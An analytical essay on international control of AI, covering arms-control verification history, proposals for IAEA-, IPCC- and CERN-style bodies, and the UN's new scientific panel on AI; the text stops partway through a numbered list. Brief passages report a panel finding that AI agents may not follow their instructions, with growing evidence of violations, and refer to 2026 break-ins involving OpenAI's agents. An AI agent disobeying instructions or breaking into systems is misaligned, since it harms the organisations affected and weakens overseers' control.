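The case studies are more persuasive than the scores, because they include technologies whose prospects for control changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already photograph Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

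By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. The Soviets put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on well-known launch pads above ground. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles in the SALT talks. Other scholars attribute the agreement to better satellites or to the rough parity between the two arsenals. Vaynman and Volpe respond by citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate, which attributes analysts' new ability to distinguish the rockets to differences in the rockets and their facilities. The estimate is good evidence of what analysts could see, but parity may still explain why both governments wanted a deal by then.

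Space technology moved in the opposite direction. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for satellite inspections, because American officials expected to recognise a weapon if they saw one. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with other craft, and a vehicle that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. When the two sides discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to prove it.

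Two more rounds of talks failed in the 1980s. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration gave both of the reasons in Vaynman and Volpe's explanation. It called a comprehensive ban impossible to verify, because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites, and it warned that the information inspectors gained could pose an unacceptable risk. Hostility between the superpowers can't fully explain the failures, because they signed missile treaties with elaborate inspections in 1987 and 1991.

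Nuclear technology is the most important case for proposals to copy the IAEA. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the two uses are hard to tell apart until late in the process. States accepted inspectors anyway. Vermeer attributes this to inspectors' ability to track nuclear material. Vaynman and Volpe add that nuclear sites are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspections to steal civilian nuclear technology, but they raised no wider security objection and saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

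### How existing agreements work and fail

A theory of whether states can reach an agreement does little to explain whether they keep it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five existing arrangements by their purpose, powers, governance and record of non-compliance. The table summarizes its case studies, which describe the arrangements as they stood in 2024.

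| Arrangement | Purpose | Who checks compliance | Who decides | Breach or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Promote peaceful nuclear energy and verify that states don't build weapons | The agency's inspectors | A board of 35 states, 13 of them with advanced nuclear technology | Iran's secret programme, exposed in 2002 |
| START treaties | Reduce American and Russian nuclear arsenals | Each country, using satellites, inspections and data exchanges | A joint commission, by consensus | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended participation in 2023 |
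| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Eliminate chemical weapons | The organisation's inspectors, at short notice if a member requests it | A council of 41 states, usually by a two-thirds vote | Syria used chemical weapons after ratifying the treaty in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods | Nobody; members exchange information | All members, by consensus | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |
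| Biological Weapons Convention | Ban biological weapons | Nobody; members report on themselves | Members, at conferences every five years | A secret Soviet programme that employed over 50,000 people |

The paper's summary draws five lessons for AI. Verification is essential. Governing bodies usually give extra weight to technically advanced states while reserving seats for each region. Agreements have to balance transparency against secrecy, adapt as technology changes, and offer members some benefit, such as help with peaceful uses. The body of the paper adds that enforcement usually depends on another institution. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone, and the OPCW can suspend a member's rights but needs the Council for much stronger measures. Russia's vetoes in the Council helped protect Syria.

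Wasil and colleagues support the lesson on verification by contrasting the IAEA and the OPCW, which have inspectors, with the biological convention, which has none and failed to detect the Soviet programme. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the IAEA also missed Iran's secret nuclear work. An Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002, much as defectors revealed the Soviet programme from 1989 onwards. The IAEA could then send inspectors to Iran to establish the facts and report them to the Security Council, which the biological convention had no inspectors to do. Inspectors may thus be more valuable for confirming a suspicion than for discovering a secret, and an AI agreement would need whistleblowers and intelligence services as well.

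The paper also gives two reasons why the United States rejected a verification protocol for the biological convention in 2001. One is that the measures were too weak to catch a determined cheat, who could hide work in facilities that the treaty didn't require anyone to declare. The other is that inspections might expose proprietary information. Together they describe the dead zone quite well, since stronger inspections would have exposed more.

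A favourable technology makes a limit easier to agree on, but it can't keep a government in a treaty it wants to leave. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the most recent of the START treaties, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine, though missiles had not become harder to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe allow for such cases by claiming only that, other things being equal, technology affects cooperation.

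Wasil and colleagues compare five arrangements that states did agree to, so their comparison can't show which technologies states could never agree to limit. It is more useful for deciding what to include in a treaty once states want one. For example, the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member that obstructs it, and adding one would be hard because every decision requires consensus.

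### Do limits need inspectors?

Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, considers inspection much less important than Wasil and colleagues do. Some successful bans have no verification system. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, he argues that fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind restrains countries in war. European armies didn't use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, but Japan used it against China, which had none.

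Scharre puts more weight on simplicity. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he thinks rivals find it easier to settle on "no gas" than on some amount of gas in some circumstances. Britain and Germany also tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians, but that restraint collapsed, partly because the line was much less clear than "no gas". Complete bans have generally done better than rules about how to use a weapon. It also helps if only a few countries need to take part. In their 2022 study, he and Megan Lamberth likewise treat verification as only one factor in whether a limit on AI is feasible.

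Scharre lists biological weapons among the bans that have done relatively well, whereas Wasil and colleagues use the treaty banning them to show what happens without verification. They disagree largely because Scharre mainly asks whether armies use a weapon, while Wasil and colleagues ask whether states secretly make it. For AI, whether states secretly build a system will often matter more than whether they use it. Fear of retaliation might stop a government from launching an AI-run cyberattack, but it does not prevent a dangerous system from escaping a laboratory by accident.

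Vaynman and Volpe's data help reconcile the two positions. In eight episodes, states limited a weapon without inspections because they could check compliance from outside. The clearest example is the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. Intelligence services could watch the shipyards. So verification may always be useful, but inspectors are essential only when states can't check compliance from outside.

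### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to international control of AI "insurmountable", for two reasons. They expect military AI to look just like civilian AI from outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in source code. They also expect AI to spread through most weapons and most industries, so a government that let a rival examine its algorithms could reveal secrets about many other things.

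AI isn't one of Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies, though, and their rules would exclude it. They leave out anything that is only a component of weapons, improves weapons' performance, helps to manufacture them or supports the forces that use them. The article's online appendix gives semiconductors and high-performance computers as examples of excluded technologies. Both would score as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Including them would have made the theory look stronger, since no international agreement limits them. Vaynman and Volpe left them out because states had little to gain from jointly limiting them and never seriously considered it.

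That was a fair way to treat the data, but it makes the conclusion about AI an extrapolation. The failures in the dead zone involve finished weapons and weapon platforms, and in the excluded cases governments never strongly wanted limits. No episode therefore shows what happens when governments strongly want to limit a general-purpose technology.

The closest precedent in the appendix is discouraging. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms manufacture in Germany, and Allied inspectors had far more access than any modern state would grant a rival. They had to cover some 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors often couldn't tell which machines were for weapons, and the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under cover of railway work. Even generous access may therefore not be enough when the equipment has many uses.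 Chips present a similar problem, and possibly a harder one, because inspectors at an artillery factory could at least look for a finished gun.

An AI agreement could, however, cover military and civilian systems alike. Casar's bill would stop training above a computing threshold, whatever the model is for. Under a similar treaty, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training runs from permitted computing, such as answering customers' questions with a finished model. That is a different problem from distinguishing military systems from civilian ones, and Vaynman and Volpe's scores don't show how hard it is.

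Wasil and colleagues mention hardware that would alert an international authority when it detects unauthorised code or unusual networking between chips. If such devices worked, they could reveal less than a person reading the code would. Each side would still have to trust that the devices weren't spying for the other and that nobody had tampered with them. A threshold on computing power also fails Scharre's test of simplicity, because it invites arguments about how much is too much. Negotiators would probably have to revise it as developers learned to build more capable models with less computing power.

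Inspections could still expose secrets under either kind of rule. When METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, their findings helped the company fix them. But an inspector from a rival government who found the same vulnerabilities would learn ways to attack the company.

Nuclear history is only a partial guide to whether states will want to limit AI at all. A study of early nuclear diplomacy, also excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, points out that additional nuclear weapons add much less strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack. AI has no obvious point at which further improvements become less valuable in this way. If more capable AI always brings more advantage, governments have less reason to agree on a limit.

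For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess. Other states can then observe the effects of an action without inspecting any software, but they can react only after the damage is done. One such rule already has some support. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report cited in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The rule is about as simple as "no gas". Neither country can easily check the other's command systems, so the rule depends largely on each believing that it would be foolish to let AI control its nuclear weapons.

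### Making military AI easier to recognise

In a chapter for the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe are somewhat more hopeful. They still think an "IAEA for AI" would fail, because inspecting advanced models would reveal far more than inspecting reactors does. But they argue that distinguishability is partly a matter of choice. The 2023 article presents the separation of missiles from space rockets mostly as a fact about technology and deployment, while the chapter uses it as an example of policy. Governments decided to put missiles in silos for reasons of their own, which also made the missiles recognisable.

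The choice matters because AI may otherwise make ordinary weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a cargo vessel with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could pass for a merchant ship. Parcel delivery drones could switch to military tasks after some software retraining. If this happens widely, weapons that states can limit today would end up in the dead zone along with AI.

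Vaynman and Volpe therefore want states to mark military AI. They suggest digital watermarks, special chips, isolated networks, and a requirement that military systems explain their decisions in terms people can follow. They doubt that one dominant country could impose such standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite American restrictions on chips, which suggests to them that nobody controls the supply well enough to do so. An agreement between two powers would also leave out too many others, including the companies that do most of the development.

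Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms, which would set standards for its members and stricter conditions for everyone else. They model it on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict sales to outsiders. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to markets, or get help with enforcement that only states can provide. The American chemical industry, for instance, stood to lose as much as $600 million a year if exclusion from the Chemical Weapons Convention shut it out of regulated markets. This may also help explain why states agreed to inspections of the chemical industry despite its many civilian uses.

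Watermarks are a weak way to identify AI weapons, because a government that wanted to cheat could leave them out without making the weapons less effective. An unmarked system would therefore prove nothing. A silo is a reliable sign of a missile because it protects the missile, and a state that left its missiles in the open to disguise them would make them easier to destroy. Separate chips and networks are better candidates than watermarks, since they improve security and cost money to duplicate.

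The chapter proposes regular audits of military AI and monitoring of development sites, which would catch some cheats. But according to the theory, states will refuse such intrusive inspection. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge part of the difficulty in a footnote. Their cartel can work only if no country can gain a decisive advantage by reaching advanced AI first, if blurring the line between military and civilian systems brings no large or lasting benefit, and if the rules don't force companies to reveal information that would weaken them. Any secret lead would also have to be short.

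They expect secret leads to be short because private companies develop AI in public view and have strong commercial reasons to announce what they build. That assumption was reasonable in 2025, but Anthropic's restricted computing clusters make it less safe, because restrictions that make a model harder to steal also make it harder for a rival government to know about.

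## Which international bodies have been proposed as models for AI?

Vaynman and Volpe's objection to an "IAEA for AI" concerns inspections. But inspection is only one of the IAEA's jobs, and many people who want an international body for AI aren't asking for inspectors. Some want a panel of scientists, and others a shared laboratory or a fund that gives poorer countries access to AI. Maas and Villalobos collected these proposals in a survey for the Institute for Law & AI.

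Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches to governing AI internationally and focus mostly on one, creating new organisations modelled on older ones. They give less space to inventing organisations without real precedent, and leave aside approaches that rely on national regulation, existing law or existing organisations. They use "institution" loosely, to include formal bodies such as the World Trade Organization, small treaty secretariats and informal clubs such as the G7.

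The survey covers 35 common precedents, 24 neglected ones and 49 proposals for AI. It sorts all of them into seven models by function and records the criticisms of each model.

These proposals are easier to distinguish by function than by name, because some different proposals share a name. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International AI Organisation would be a forum in which states discuss AI and agree on voluntary standards. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would certify countries and help shut uncertified ones out of foreign markets. The abbreviation IAIA stands for two different proposed agencies and an agreement on accidents involving autonomous weapons.

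### Scientific panels and political forums

A body for scientific consensus-building tries to give governments a shared understanding of the facts and lets them decide how to respond. The leading precedent is the IPCC. In 2018 France and Canada envisaged a similar intergovernmental panel on AI, but the project became a looser partnership. In 2023 Mulgan and colleagues made a more detailed proposal for a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a database of AI incidents and a register of crucial systems, help countries draft laws, and publish an annual report.

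Roberts objects that AI governance is too immature for a body like the IPCC, which followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments. Scientists also agree much less about some AI risks than about climate change. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, so this objection can now be tested in practice.

Institutions for political consensus-building and norm-setting help states agree on a response. They give states a place to negotiate, put pressure on reluctant ones, and issue informal rules while a treaty is still out of reach. The best-known precedents are the regular conferences of the countries that joined the UN climate convention. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposed forum is of this kind. It would start with non-binding rules and little formality, and a neutral country would host it.

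The main criticism is that a forum open to everyone moves slowly and tends to settle for whatever its least willing member will accept. A small club of like-minded states can agree faster. Defenders of broad membership reply that a club without China would produce a fractured and ineffective regime, or that talks might collapse over who was invited.

The reply is strong for AI, as one of the neglected precedents shows. In 1998 Canada and Norway started a group that grew to 11 states, and Maas and Villalobos credit it with an outsized role in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and in founding the International Criminal Court. The credit for the mine ban is doubtful, since states began signing that treaty in December 1997, before the group existed. More importantly, the United States, China and Russia never joined either agreement. A mine ban can still do much good without them because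 many other armies use mines, but an AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out the companies that develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

### Standards and inspections

Institutions that coordinate policy and regulation try to make national rules compatible. Some write detailed rules, as ICAO does, while others help governments carry out agreed policies or certify that they have done so. Trager and colleagues propose that each country have its own AI regulator and that an international organisation check whether the country meets common standards. Members would put up trade barriers against countries that failed to meet the standards, and against countries whose products contained AI from them.

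This design partly avoids exposing secrets, because a country's own officials would inspect its companies. Foreigners would see only how the regulator works, but they would have to trust what it told them. Trager and colleagues would also let the organisation monitor companies directly on behalf of governments that cannot yet do it themselves.

Critics doubt that such an organisation could update its standards quickly enough or persuade states to take part. The trade barriers are meant to solve the second problem. They would work well against a country that needs to export AI to the members, but excluding a country whose AI the members depend on would hurt the members too. The barriers are therefore weakest against the leading developers. The survey includes von Ingersleben's more hopeful observation that American and Chinese engineers readily collaborate on technical AI standards, though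 their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones.

An especially large number of proposals are for bodies that enforce standards or restrictions. These bodies aim to stop anyone from making, spreading or recklessly deploying a dangerous technology, usually through bans, licences, export controls and inspections. The leading precedent is the IAEA, particularly the department that inspects nuclear sites. Chesterman proposes a version for AI with a short list of prohibitions, covering weapons that operate without meaningful human control and systems that might be impossible to control or contain. His agency would also develop forensic methods for identifying who was responsible for a "rogue" AI.

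Several critics criticise the comparison with nuclear technology. Stewart argues that nobody can safeguard AI systems the way the IAEA safeguards nuclear material. Drexel and Depp think that even if the technical problems were solved, states would rarely agree to such intense oversight. Howard objects to the goal of central control over advanced AI because it would favour the companies that already lead and any malicious group willing to steal their models.

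Stewart thinks the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess how well a country is prepared to regulate nuclear technology, hold better lessons for AI than its inspections do. A country that asks for advice has less reason to hide things. But it can also ignore the advice, so such missions would help careless governments much more than they would restrain dishonest ones.

Another criticism is that the IAEA took too long to become effective. States founded it in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role in nonproliferation only after the NPT of 1968, and its inspectors gained much stronger powers in 1997. AI developers may move too fast for governments to wait 40 years. But this history could also justify founding a weak agency early, since the states that negotiated the NPT could assign inspections to an existing organisation.

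### Emergencies, shared laboratories and shared benefits

Stabilization and emergency response bodies look for weaknesses in a system, warn of accidents and coordinate the response. Among these, writers on AI most often cite the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and financial regulators. Bremmer and Suleyman propose a Geotechnology Stability Board that would coordinate national regulators and stop technology companies from escaping rules by moving their headquarters. It could also block people from uploading highly dangerous models.

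The main criticism of this model comes from Maas and Villalobos themselves, as few other people had written about it. They warn that an institution that reacts to dangerous AI after its release may be far too late. This is convincing for an AI model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, but less so for incidents like the break-ins of 2026, when OpenAI could still stop its own agents and the affected organisations needed to know what had happened. The convention that states adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident is a neglected precedent that fits such incidents well. It requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

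International joint research pools money and talent for a common scientific goal, and CERN is the usual precedent. The proposals differ so much that a supporter of one might well oppose another. Slusallek wants a "CERN for AI" in which data and knowledge flow freely among the participants. Miotti wants a single laboratory to be the only one in the world developing advanced AI. It would share its discoveries once it had shown them to be safe, and a moratorium would stop everyone else from building models that use more than a set amount of computing power. This laboratory is closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946 than to CERN. The plan was an American proposal to give an international authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. Miotti's laboratory would also need inspectors to find rival projects.

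Critics worry that a joint laboratory would leak dangerous models and draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. Ho and colleagues, who propose a safety laboratory as one of four separate bodies, suggest reducing the risk of leaks by dividing up sensitive information and limiting access to models. Kaushik and Korda object to large government projects to make AI safe. They argue that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, while AI researchers disagree about what safety means and how to achieve it. This objection applies to a crash programme with one design, but much less to an institution like CERN, which runs many experiments at once.

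Institutions that distribute benefits or access bring a technology to people who would otherwise go without it. Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, is a common precedent. When the technology is dangerous, access usually comes with conditions. Stafford and Trager propose such a bargain for AI, based on the NPT. If one country has a clear lead and the others have no hope of catching up, the leader can keep its position by sharing its technology, or the wealth from it, in return for the others' promise not to race.

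Stafford and Trager's bargain depends on how far behind the other countries are. By one estimate in the UN panel's first report, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the remaining countries shared 10%. Many of those remaining countries might find the offer attractive. China, the rival that worries Washington most, probably would not if its models are as close behind American ones as Amodei thinks.

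Sharing AI could also spread dangerous capabilities, and conditions on access reduce that risk only if someone can enforce them. Veale and colleagues also raise the problem of who sets the conditions, describing a "paradox of participation" in which existing AI initiatives invite representatives of poorer countries without giving them the resources or institutional changes they would need to have real influence.

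### Sorting without scoring

Maas and Villalobos don't rank the seven models or score them on common dimensions. They acknowledge that they haven't always assessed how well a model would work, and they recommend studying effectiveness next. They also find most proposals too vague to assess properly, because few specify the features an institution would need.

Counting criticisms would be a poor way to fill this gap, because the count would mostly reflect how much attention each proposal has received. Enforcement has many critics partly because many people have proposed it, and emergency response isn't a safer choice just because it has drawn few objections.

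Sorting by function has an advantage over a matrix, and the clearest example is the IAEA, which appears under four of the survey's seven models. The table below adds what each function requires, which Maas and Villalobos do not systematically record.

| Function | What the IAEA contributes | What the function requires |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Nuclear safety standards | Experts who agree on safe practice, and states willing to adopt it |
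| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Inspections of nuclear sites | Something inspectors can count, and states willing to admit them |
| Stabilization and emergency response | The system for early notice of nuclear accidents | States that notice an accident and admit to it |
| Distribution of benefits or access | A reserve of reactor fuel, and help with civilian technology | A benefit that states want and the agency can withhold |

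Someone who accepts Vaynman and Volpe's argument against inspections can reject the second row and still support the other three. Vermeer's matrix has a single column for nuclear technology. He recommends borrowing only elements of nuclear governance, but the matrix can't show which elements would still apply if AI turned out to be impossible to inspect.

Separating the functions also hides how they support one another. States would have much less reason to join an AI agency that had the IAEA's inspections but not the NPT's promise of civilian benefits. Maas and Villalobos recognise that AI might need a hybrid body with a dual mandate like the IAEA's, and sketch several combinations for other researchers to examine.

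The larger problem is that the categories contain no information about AI. Inspectors need something to count, and classifying the IAEA as an enforcement body doesn't show whether AI has anything they could count. Vermeer's table has a row for this question. A policymaker could use the survey to decide what an institution should do and a table like Vermeer's to judge whether that is feasible for AI.

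In his talk slides, *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Maas (2024) recommends combining the best features of several institutions instead of copying one. States could create one organisation with several functions, or several organisations that coordinate closely. He also prefers majority voting to consensus. Majority voting would prevent obstruction like Russia's in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but powerful states may refuse to join a body that can outvote them.

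Maas nevertheless expects copying to remain common. He cites Reinsberg and Westerwinter, who found that states tend to model new organisations on existing ones with similar members and tasks. Copying takes little effort and reassures negotiators who can't predict how an unfamiliar design will perform. If he is right, the choice of precedent could affect what states build even when the precedent is a poor match.

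### The United Nations tries a scientific panel

Roberts's objection to an IPCC for AI is about timing, and both early and late action can go wrong. Maas gives examples of lawyers starting too soon, including a 1950s debate about a "Center of the Earth Treaty". He also points out that after the Baruch Plan failed in the late 1940s, effective governance of nuclear weapons took decades.

The UN General Assembly's resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must publish a report that reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and the panel can add shorter briefs on particular themes. Its mandate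 excludes military AI, which is awkward because the military and civilian uses of AI are so hard to tell apart.

The resolution sets rules to protect the panel's independence. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, UN staff cannot serve, and no more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups that lasts up to two days. The panel presents its report there. In the survey's terms, the UN has paired a body for scientific consensus with a forum for political consensus, much as the IPCC informs the climate conferences.

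The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the choice of members was more controversial. The Secretary-General picked 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Their terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington.

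The co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after their terms began. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

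### Did the panel need two decades of preparation?

The panel's existence shows that states can set up a scientific body for AI without the 20 years of earlier assessments that Roberts describes for the IPCC. The UN had less than two years of groundwork, from the *International AI Safety Report*. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead the report in November 2023, and it appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025.

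It is harder to say whether the panel can do the IPCC's job, partly because the UN designed it differently. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues compare the two bodies in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), a paper for the United Nations University, and approve of the decision to use independent experts. One co-author heads AI policy at the UN's digital technology office, which helped to screen the panel's candidates, so the paper is not an outside assessment.

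| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1988 | 2025 |
| Who takes part | 195 governments, which nominate experts | 40 experts in a personal capacity |
| Who approves the findings | Governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line | The panel's members |
| How often it reports | Typically every five to seven years | Every year |
| Funding | UN agencies and voluntary contributions | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

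Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments soften a summary, but it also makes it harder for them to disown the text later. The AI panel gave up this advantage for speed. That was probably the right choice, because a summary negotiated over several years would describe AI systems no longer in use.

The lack of scientific agreement on AI proved less of an obstacle than one would expect from Roberts's argument, because the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could agree on what is not known. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel concludes that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is growing. Researchers who disagree about the chance of a disaster can all accept this. In the executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing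 its risks may lead to catastrophe, but it gives no probability.

Ressa told reporters that the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). But according to a note in the report, no member has to endorse every point. This helped 40 people from very different fields publish quickly, but governments can't tell how many members support a particular sentence.

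The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is less convincing when it explains why studies disagree. An American study found that employment fell by about 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel treats this difference as evidence that a country's institutions shape how AI affects work. That may be true, but two studies can also differ because of their methods or the workers they cover. More years of assessment, like those that preceded the IPCC, would help separate these explanations.

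A different criticism of the IPCC model has held up better than Roberts's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warned that researchers who study digital technology often can't get the data they need, whereas climate scientists have plenty. They hoped an international panel would have the influence to persuade companies to share it. The UN panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to give them. The panel's mandate is to review existing research, and the resolution gives it no power to demand anything more.

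Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, went too far when he called the realities described in the report "independently verified" in a United Nations press release. The panel's independent review of the evidence is useful, but the panel can't check a company's claims about a model that outsiders haven't tested. An IPCC author, by contrast, can compare a climate model with temperature records from around the world.

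The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has trouble staying out of policy. It calls for investment in AI for neglected languages and cultures, and suggests that national safety institutes and a global fund for AI may help poorer countries. Most governments will probably welcome these mild recommendations. But the UN Secretary-General, who recommended the panel's members to the General Assembly, also proposed the fund, so critics could question whether the panel is independent enough of the UN, which created it.

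The American government already distrusts the panel. According to the Inquirer, its representative said at the February vote that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the panel's members had not been selected transparently. The first complaint is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the panel no authority over anyone. The second is more reasonable, though the UN had published its selection criteria and three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates.

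American opposition could still limit the panel's influence. Velasco and colleagues describe an international assessment of agriculture that drew on more than 400 experts between 2005 and 2008. It criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected it. If the United States also rejects the AI panel's findings, the consensus the panel was supposed to build will exclude the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

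The AI panel's future is also uncertain because it has to manage with existing staff and donations, whereas UNSCEAR, the UN committee that has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955, receives stable funding from the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027, when the panel will have presented only two reports.

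## Which precedents fit when the comparison starts from the tasks to be done?

A designer could list every task AI governance requires, then look for organisations that have done each one. The UN's scientific panel, for example, does one of these tasks by reviewing the evidence. Maas and Villalobos's survey instead sorts existing bodies and proposals by function, so a reader could easily overlook a task that nobody has tried to do. Starting from the tasks also makes it harder to recommend an agency just because it is famous.

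Ho's post for Google DeepMind sketched this method, and the white paper behind it, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), applies it. The paper starts from four aims: spreading the benefits of AI, harmonising national rules, making development and use safe, and managing the rivalry that tempts states to regulate too little. It then lists eight functions and rates whether each would serve each aim. Three of the 11 authors worked for Google DeepMind and two for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. Some of the proposed bodies would oversee those companies.

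| Function | Spreading benefits | Harmonising rules | Safe development and use | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Develop frontier AI (the most advanced systems) | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distribute AI and enable access to it | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
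| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help countries apply the standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs, such as chips and models | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

Only monitoring and control of inputs get a firm "Yes" for geopolitical risk, and states resist intrusive monitoring for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. The functions states accept more readily, such as building consensus and setting standards, get a "No" in that column. Governments could therefore have an excellent scientific panel and sensible standards but still race each other.

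### Four institutions and their problems

Ho and colleagues assign the functions to four institutions: a Commission on Frontier AI, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, a Frontier AI Collaborative and an AI Safety Project. They grouped the functions partly by whether each group had a precedent, so their method depends more on existing bodies than it first appears. They don't claim that their list is complete or their grouping the best.

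The commission would build scientific consensus. Its precedents are the IPCC, a similar body for biodiversity, and the panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. The IPCC's latest assessment as of 2023 drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and Ho and colleagues doubt that research on advanced AI could yet support anything comparable. They also expect that broad representation would make the commission more legitimate but could make agreement harder. They suspect that AI develops too fast for a commission this official, and that lighter advisory panels might work better. The UN's panel of 40 individuals is a compromise between the two.

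The governance organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. Ho and colleagues describe three levels of checking. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could audit national regulators, as ICAO does in aviation, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for laws against money laundering. Inspectors could also visit large data centres, which would partly resemble the IAEA's work.

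The organization would struggle to decide which systems to cover, because billions of people already use AI and a model that was at the frontier a year ago is now outdated and widely available.

The safety project would bring researchers together on the model of CERN and ITER, the international nuclear fusion project. It would have its own computing power and engineers, but it would need companies' permission to study their models. CERN's physicists don't need such permission, because the laboratory provides their equipment. Ho and colleagues point out that some research needs only limited access. Outsiders can develop safety tests through an ordinary online connection to a model, while studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, though not necessarily those of the newest model. Joint appointments could reduce the risk that the project draws safety researchers away from the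 companies.

The descriptions of the four institutions contain little about controlling inputs. The existing example is the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use to keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Three states impose these controls on a fourth, so they are a poor model for an international institution. Yet Ho and colleagues expect controlling inputs to matter more if training becomes cheap. They cite estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years.

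### Taking one rule through a certification scheme

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, turn the middle level of checking into a full design. Trager, Ho and Allison Carnegie worked on both papers. The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, not companies. One of the rules they suggest is a licence for training any model with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, which would work as follows:

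1. The IAIO writes the standard together with national regulators and companies.
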